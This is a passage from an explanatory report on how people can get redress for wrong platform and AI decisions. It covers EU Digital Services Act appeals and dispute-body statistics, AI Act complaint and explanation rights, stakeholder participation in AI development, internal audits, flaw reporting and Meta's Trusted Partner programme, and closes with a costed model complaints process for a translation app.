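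Persuading twice as many people to appeal would correct another 800 errors at the first platform, while halving its error rate would spare 10,000 people a wrong decision. An appeals system therefore does far more good if the company uses the appeals to find out what its moderators keep getting wrong.

### Winning by default

Very few users go beyond the internal complaint. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that companies decided. At that rate, the 2,960 appeals in the example would lead to about one dispute.

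Users who go further usually win, at least formally. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that companies may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. The records of one dispute body point to a simpler explanation, that platforms often don't send the evidence.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The Centre, which is based in Ireland, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

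| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre can rule in the user's favour without seeing it. Users won 88% of cases when these default decisions are included, and 59% of cases in which the Centre could examine the content.

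Suspended users like the baker are the most likely to get a default. The Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but had reviewed the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those, though platforms may have been more likely to send evidence when they expected to win. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they could not find the content, or sent the short biography from the user's profile instead.

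After 65 days, the average wait, the baker might therefore receive a decision in her favour from people who had never seen the evidence, and Meta could ignore that decision.

A user's chance of getting an account back depends heavily on the company. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, whereas Meta's did in around 13%. Complainants got what they wanted from TikTok in 69% of cases, from LinkedIn in 53% and from Meta in less than 7%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the growth of dispute settlement, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour TikTok.

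These companies operate under the same law, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Scale doesn't convincingly explain it either, since TikTok decided 15.4 million internal complaints in six months. Meta may have systems that make old content hard to retrieve, it may disagree with the decisions more often, or it may not think they are worth the effort of carrying out. The third possibility is closest to what critics allege, but we can't tell from the figures which is right.

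TikTok does not always comply, either. Three civil society groups brought the Centre more than 1,000 disputes, mostly about hate speech, over content that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had left up and that the Centre could examine. It decided for the groups in 68% of these disputes, but knew of only a handful in which the platform had acted on its decision.

Some users do benefit. A Czech photographer complained to the Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude that complied with its rules. Meta restored the photo the following March.

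### The Meta bans of 2025

In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, in some cases after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Users in Britain and the United States could fill in Meta's own appeal form. If that failed, they could pay for a Meta Verified subscription in the hope of reaching staff, go to court, or try to interest a journalist. The BBC reported that Meta restored several accounts after its reporters contacted the company's press office. In the cases described in the 2021 study of AI in India, activists with direct contacts had played a similar part.

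Users in the EU had a right to reasons for a platform's decision and to a review that was not wholly automated. From June 2025 they could also appeal a suspension to Appeals Centre Europe, but the Centre does not hear disputes about child sexual abuse material, impersonation or hacked accounts. Users falsely accused of the most serious offences may therefore have had to find another dispute body or go to court. Most other users would probably have received a default decision. Even with a favourable decision, a user in Belgium could have remained locked out, as could a user in Britain who had no decision.

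A fair comparison would require knowing what share of wrongly banned people in each place got their accounts back, and how long it took. Those figures are missing, but the ban wave suggests that the DSA gave Europeans a much better appeals procedure and perhaps only a slightly better chance of recovering their Facebook accounts.

The Commission has more power over the internal complaint stage, where companies have binding duties. It can fine companies up to 6% of global revenue for breaches, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Meta has promised to make it easier for EU users of Facebook and Instagram to report content and to complain about its decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026) points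 out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the promise spares Meta a fine but does not solve the problem of unjustified suspensions.

### Who should pay for an appeal?

Platforms object that they must pay for out-of-court disputes even when they win. The technology industry association CCIA Europe raised this early on in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024). Sullivan and colleagues, writing from the perspective of an industry partnership on online safety, think this arrangement encourages quantity over quality. The DSA allows dispute bodies to charge users a nominal fee, but users can choose among eleven bodies and naturally prefer a free one. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it. A Hungarian body charged about €10 until March 2026, when its regulator cut the fee to zero.

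Sullivan and colleagues also describe an experiment that influenced the law. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when complainants could take a dispute to an outside body. In the game, the body's decisions were binding, complainants paid a significant fee that they got back only if they won, and the platform paid the body only if it lost. The final DSA made the decisions non-binding and the fee optional, so the experiment is weak evidence that Europe's actual system will make platforms more careful.

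The complaint about quantity has some support, since almost half of the 24,000 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received were outside its scope or lacked necessary information. But users who misunderstand the rules are not necessarily abusing them, and a dispute body can already make users pay the platform's costs if they have manifestly acted in bad faith. A refundable €5 fee might easily deter someone who half believes the suspension was deserved, though it would hardly deter the baker, who is losing orders every day.

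Platforms can also avoid some of the work by correcting mistakes sooner. In 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed, the platform changed its decision before the body had to rule on the substance.

### Junk appeals and empty compliance

The DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing internal complaints from anyone who, after a warning, frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 92%. A suspension is milder than the fine that India's data protection law allows for a frivolous grievance, but the company itself decides which complaints are unfounded. YouTube also reverses few of its decisions, so it may receive unusually many unfounded complaints, or it may dismiss complaints too quickly. Outsiders would have to read a sample of the rejected complaints to find out.

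A company can also follow the procedure without seriously considering the complaint. The rule against purely automated decisions sets no minimum time for human review, so an employee who spends ten seconds approving the software's choice might satisfy it. Eder and colleagues report that some platforms have sent dispute bodies only brief or standardised submissions. The default decisions are a stronger sign that platforms treat the process as a formality, since a platform that sends no evidence loses the case but can then disregard the decision.

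Appeals Centre Europe's initial funding may raise concerns about its independence. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded to review its content decisions. Appeals Centre Europe has nonetheless decided against Meta thousands of times and criticises it by name.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, conducted externally, found the system "operational and developing". It lists five problem areas: which decisions users can dispute, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, fees, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on how the DSA is working, including both kinds of appeal, according to The Brussels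 Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The most obvious weakness is that out-of-court decisions are not binding. Legislators rejected making them binding the first time because critics feared it would privatise the courts.

### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first AI chatbot it had designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). It classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

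The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

The DSA's rights to an internal complaint and an outside review apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so they do not seem to cover ChatGPT as a search engine. A user wrongly banned by OpenAI would probably have to rely on the company's own appeals process or a court. The DSA requires online intermediaries to offer users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, but it does not require the person who answers to reverse a decision.

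Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act cover decisions about users' content, accounts and earnings, so even a full right of appeal under them would not help someone who was given a wrong answer. If the shopkeeper in Patna lived in Paris, she could not use them to challenge the wrong tax date that led to her penalty.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products are safe. The authority takes complaints into account in its inspections, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a remedy.

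Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Suppose a bank in Lyon refuses a woman a loan because of a credit-scoring model. If the refusal seriously affects her and she believes it harms her fundamental rights, she can require the bank to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the bank to reconsider, so she would have to use the explanation to argue her case elsewhere, for instance under the GDPR's right to contest some automated decisions.

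Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, but not these two articles. The delay could still weaken Article 86, because it would include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

### Redress across 135 countries

Most countries are further from enforceable rights than the EU is. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well governments in 135 countries and jurisdictions protect people from harm by AI. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Some 126 governments had committed to responsible AI, but only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies, which come closest to Bovens's idea of a forum. The researchers found evidence that governments were implementing 55% of active policy frameworks, and 45% of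 those in the Global South.

The Index calls on governments to create clear routes to redress. Where an active framework covered a policy area, the rules were binding in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. The EU's AI Act accounted for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the Index's first edition. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, president of a charitable foundation, attributes the gap between North and South to bargaining power rather than legal skill, because poorer countries have to regulate technology they depend on and cannot yet replace.

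The Index measures what governments do, not how companies treat people who complain. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a suspended user, such as the baker in Ghent, will get her account back, even with the DSA's protections.

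## Involving affected people in commercial AI development

Europe's appeal rights apply only after a company has made a decision that someone wants to challenge. Companies could also involve affected people earlier, when it is still possible to change or drop a product. AI developers do consult outsiders, but mostly experts and people likely to use the product, and mostly after making the main choices. Consultation before launch would also do little for the tenant who has already lost €900, so it matters whether a practice gives anyone the power to remedy harm afterwards.

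### Who gets consulted

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the aims of stakeholder involvement in official guidance with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the industry, surveyed 130 AI practitioners online and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted involvement to rebalance decision-making power, and 15 wanted it to help the public scrutinise AI.

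The practitioners involved people mostly for commercial reasons. Asked about one system they had worked on, 58% said they wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people it affected. Just 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason.

The biggest gap concerns people who never use the system:

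| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected them | Practitioners who involved them | Involved where practitioners expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |

The last column is calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix. Some practitioners involved groups they did not expect to affect, so the 11% and 4% overstate how often affected people had a say. Practitioners who expected to affect the public involved it in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expecting to affect a group and involving it, but with so few cases, their test could easily have missed one.

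Eight of the ten interviewees also said that most outside involvement happened in the later stages of development. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). None of the interviewees described choosing a system's purpose together with users or other affected people. A tenant who tests a nearly finished translation app can say that a button is too small, but it is too late for her to ask whether the app should translate legal letters without a warning.

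Eight interviewees saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what outsiders might say. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared about the publicity: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Nearly half wished their managers would give broader involvement a higher priority. Indifference among practitioners therefore seems a poor explanation for the gap. Their managers' attitudes might explain it better, but most of the evidence about managers comes from their staff.

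The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentages do not describe the industry. Kallina and colleagues found 99 of the 130 practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Of the practitioners, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and 78% had at most three years' experience with AI systems. People with so little experience may not know whom their managers consulted before a project began. On the other hand, the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it. About two-thirds of the systems were for an organisation's internal use, where consulting the general public may make little sense.

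### Participation in commercial labs

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin et al., 2023) had found much the same in 12 interviews, nine of them with people in commercial AI labs. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation but struggled to name examples from their own companies. The method they mentioned most often was asking outside experts about a product's design. Published examples were also few, and included a citizens' jury that the Royal Society of Arts ran with Google DeepMind and assemblies on climate misinformation that the Behavioural Insights Team organised with Meta.

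Involving affected people was expensive, no team was clearly responsible for it, and few staff had experience working with communities. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

General-purpose models made participation even harder. People can give useful answers about a particular product, but one interviewee had worked on a project that asked members of the public about AI models in general. The project lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Similarly, the tenant could say a lot about translated letters but very little about the language model that produced them.

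Groves and colleagues concluded that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. Their twelve interviews, which ended in January 2023, are not enough to establish this for the whole industry. But the later survey supports the same conclusion, and its questions were about particular systems rather than participation in general.

### Arnstein's ladder

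Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, proposed a way to tell consultation from a share in decisions. Her "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) has eight rungs, which she divided into three groups. Suppose the translation company invites fifty recent immigrants to discuss how it handles official letters. What it does next determines which group the exercise belongs to:

| Group | Rungs | What the company might do |
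|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Photograph the meeting for an advertisement, or teach the guests to trust the app |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Explain its plans, ask for opinions, or give two guests seats on a committee that can outvote them |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Agree not to release the feature without the group's consent, or let the group run it |

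Groves and colleagues placed the methods their interviewees mentioned on this ladder, with citizens' juries under citizen power, co-design and user testing under tokenism, and surveys under non-participation. Sorting by method is doubtful, however, because a jury whose verdict the company can ignore has less power than a survey whose result it has promised to follow. A better test is how the company responds when participants reject its plans.

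Giving participants more power is not always better. Nobody elected the fifty immigrants, and a veto would let them block a feature that millions of other people need.

### The charge of participation-washing

A company can use the language of participation to make itself look more democratic than it is. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

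Sloane and colleagues count as work many activities that most people would not call participation. In their view, drivers whose phones reveal how fast traffic is moving are working for Google Maps, and so is anyone who labels pictures to prove that they are human. If that is right, the transactional framing misdescribes the exchange, because the tenant who received a free translation also did unpaid work on the product. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to refuse and pay those who contribute. By consultation they mean short projects in which designers ask for views and keep control. Justice, they argue, requires long partnerships that benefit both sides, which they doubt a profit-making company can achieve.

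*Power to the People?* (2022) takes a narrower view of participation, arguing that people participate only if they know they are doing so. The tenant's log would then be data collection, and calling it participation would make it sound more voluntary than it was. The paper still supports much of the charge. It describes how large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the companies did not need to benefit the people who helped and were very unlikely to empower them.

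Another approach is to hire people who know how to run participation well. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines "brokers", who bring developers and participants together and try to manage the power difference between them. A good broker might stop engineers from dominating a meeting, but could do little about a manager who wants a different outcome than the participants do.

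The charge of "participation-washing" may also discourage companies from involving people. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed used the term, and the researchers concluded that worries about exploitation had become a barrier to participation. A company can avoid the charge by consulting nobody, which would be a bad outcome. Ten tenants who compared letters with their translations might have caught "after 3 March" without having any power. That would be respectable product testing, but the charge is fair if the company then claims that tenants helped govern the app.

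### Choosing the problem together

In the most ambitious form of co-design, developers and affected people decide together what to build, before anyone has fixed the purpose or spent the budget, and they can conclude that the product should not exist. Sloane and colleagues trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use at work. The 2021 study of AI in India recommended something similar, but there is hardly any evidence of it in commercial AI, since none of the people Kallina and colleagues interviewed had done it. Kallina and colleagues suggest that the law should require an impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the company reports how it agreed the purpose with affected people.

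Tattle, an Indian group that builds datasets about online abuse, has come closer to involving affected people, although it does not sell AI products. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe how contributors to a list of slurs pointed out that some sexual insults also demean sex workers and suggested "profession" as a new label. In a project on the safety of language models, contributors argued that the "sex-related crimes" category should focus on sexual violence.

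But Tattle had already decided to work on online abuse. Some of the journalists it approached had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. A company that took co-design seriously would need to hear that question before committing its money, and be willing to spend it on something else.

### Paid panels and visits

A company can also recruit a panel of affected people, pay them and ask their advice regularly. Tattle's workshops show what this might cost. Tattle paid its contributors Rs 1,200 (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. It gave them access to counselling and let them see the abusive material only during workshops. It had money left over at the end, so it paid them another Rs 932 per workshop.

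Even if all 23 contributors to the language-model project had attended all six workshops, their pay would have totalled only about $4,200, or around $2 for each of the 2,000 prompts, excluding staff time and counselling. Tattle nevertheless learned that funders were unlikely to pay for larger datasets made this way, because they would consider the method too expensive.

Paying the contributors well did not make them decision-makers. When Chandhiramowuli and colleagues asked whether technology companies should get the data, most contributors said Tattle should decide. Some leaned towards giving it to platforms for free if that would protect people from abuse. Many had demanding work elsewhere and did not see dealing with platforms as their expertise. A company that offers its panel a vote should therefore pay members for the time they need to prepare. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues add that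 including people in a dataset does not repair the harm they suffered, because they still have no authority to hold platforms to account.

Engineers could also visit the people their products affect. An engineer who spent a day at an advice centre for immigrants might see letters whose deadlines the app had mistranslated, and consequences that aren't recorded in the log. The visit would not give the people there any power over the product. There is little evidence on how well such visits work, though watching videos of garment workers changed one engineer's view of a project.

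### Internal audits before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose that a dedicated team of employees should audit a product before its launch. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google. Their procedure, SMACTR, takes its name from its five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for and whom it could harm. The product team states the ethical principles it intends to follow.
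2. Mapping: the auditors record who is building each part, interview them and begin a list of ways the product could fail.
3. Artifact collection: the auditors gather the documents on the data, the model and the design, and ask for any that are missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: the auditors and engineers draw up a plan for repairs, which helps managers decide whether to launch.

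Raji and colleagues illustrate this with audits for two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The audit finds that the booth may exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, so the engineers retrain the model on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child to die, so the company might cancel the project.

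In the translation app, an audit might rank wrong deadlines as a severe risk that the supplier's average score does not show. The auditors' findings would inform the launch decision, but the auditors could not stop the launch, and they would judge the product against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues want marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, but do not give them a vote on the launch. They also admit that auditors share their employer's interests, and note that internal audits in industries such as aviation are only one part of a wider system of checks.

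People outside the company cannot easily repeat an internal audit. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that SMACTR relies on the company's cooperation, and develops a method for outsiders who have only part of the code. An internal audit could still help someone who complains later, because its files would show whether the company knew about a risk. Fear of liability, which ended the testing of Idaho's Medicaid formula, may therefore make companies reluctant to do internal audits.

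### Reporting flaws from outside

Outsiders often find faults that a company's own tests missed. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such faults, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected those competitors' models.

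FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with six required fields. People first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. They can send other reports to several developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that helped develop the form.

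The form would cover the tenant's mistranslation, and one report could reach both the app company and the supplier of its model. Neither would have to reply, repair the model or pay her. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether companies fix flaws faster when they are reported this way. Someone who has just lost her home may also find the form harder to use than a security researcher does.

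### Meta's Trusted Partners

Local organisations can pass on complaints from people who would struggle to reach a company themselves. In Meta's Trusted Partner programme, such organisations use a separate channel to report death threats, hacked accounts, incitement to violence and other problems on Facebook and Instagram. Meta names Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan among its partners. According to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), the programme had 465 partners in 122 countries in February 2023, and Meta did not pay them.

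Internews, a charity that supports independent media, is itself one of Meta's partners, and its review drew on the experiences of 24 partners. Almost all those it interviewed had waited more than a month for some replies from Meta, and Internews once waited 232 days. After the Russian invasion of 2022, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 72 hours, while those in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months over similar reports. Internews took this as proof that Meta could respond quickly wherever it chose to invest. Partners with personal contacts at Meta got better responses by messaging those contacts directly.

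Meta had agreed to carry out the review jointly, but withdrew in 2022. It said that so small a sample did not give "a full or accurate picture", according to Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit*. Its own figures are much better:

| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
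| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |

The figures come from Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, and they do not necessarily contradict Internews. Some partners could have waited very long even with a median of about a day, and 31% of cases in the 2022 quarter took more than five days. If each item were a separate case, the number of slow cases would have risen from about 3,700 to 9,300 a quarter, although their share fell. The median may also leave out reports that never got a final response. Meta groups its figures by world region, so they do not show how long partners in Ethiopia waited.

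Internews had asked Meta for response times without success. Meta published these figures after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which had examined a video from Haiti of people trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member. Meta took eight days to remove the video after a Trusted Partner reported it. The partners supplied local knowledge, but only a body with a recognised right to question Meta obtained an account of the delays.

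### A complaints process for one product team

The translation company could combine several of these practices. Suppose it receives a thousand complaints a day and offers a short form, open to anyone, asking whether they have suffered a serious loss or face an urgent deadline. Twenty people a day say yes, and a reviewer spends an hour on each case. Software groups the other complaints by type of error, and staff read a sample.

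The process has four main parts:

- An owner: one senior manager is responsible for every serious complaint and reports to the chief executive. Her pay does not depend on user numbers or release dates.
- A deadline: urgent cases get an answer within two working days and the rest within ten, with reasons. If the company misses the deadline, it pays any documented claim of up to €1,000.
- A budget: the owner can pay claims of up to €1,000 without asking anyone's permission.
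- The power to stop a release: every confirmed serious error becomes a permanent test. If a new version gets one wrong that the current version gets right, the owner can block it. Only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing.

A paid panel of eight people, including recent immigrants and a housing adviser, hears appeals from anyone whose claim the owner rejects. Its decisions bind the company up to the same €1,000. On Arnstein's ladder, the panel has real power over small claims but only an advisory role in the app's design.

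The tenant sends in the letter, the translation and her moving receipts. A reviewer who reads both languages confirms the mistake, and the company pays her and her flatmate their €900. The flatmate could have claimed separately without an account. The company cannot repair the supplier's model, so it starts showing the original date beside each translated one. When the supplier's next version scores better on average but gets a previously corrected deadline wrong, the owner refuses to release it.

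The costs might look like this:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 × €60,000 | €240,000 |
| Outside translators | 7,300 cases × €40 | €292,000 |
| Compensation | 3,650 successful claims × €200 on average | €730,000 |
| Total | | €1,262,000 |

At ten million translations a day, that is about a thirtieth of a cent each, excluding the cost of the owner and the panel. The company would still have to find the money, perhaps by charging letting agencies more. Compensation would also attract some false claims, though the log and the receipts should expose many of them.

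The owner is still an employee, and her power is worthless if the chief executive always overrules her. A law requiring the company to have such a process would protect the process better than a promise. People with larger losses would still need to go to court.

The process would miss people who never complain. The team could contact 200 users a month, with their permission, six weeks after they translate a letter containing a date. Suppose two of them report a serious loss that they had not complained about. If users translate 100,000 such letters a month, the estimate would be about 1,000 unreported losses a month, though with so small a sample the true number could be from about 120 to 3,600. The company receives only about 600 serious complaints a month, so its compensation budget might be much too small.
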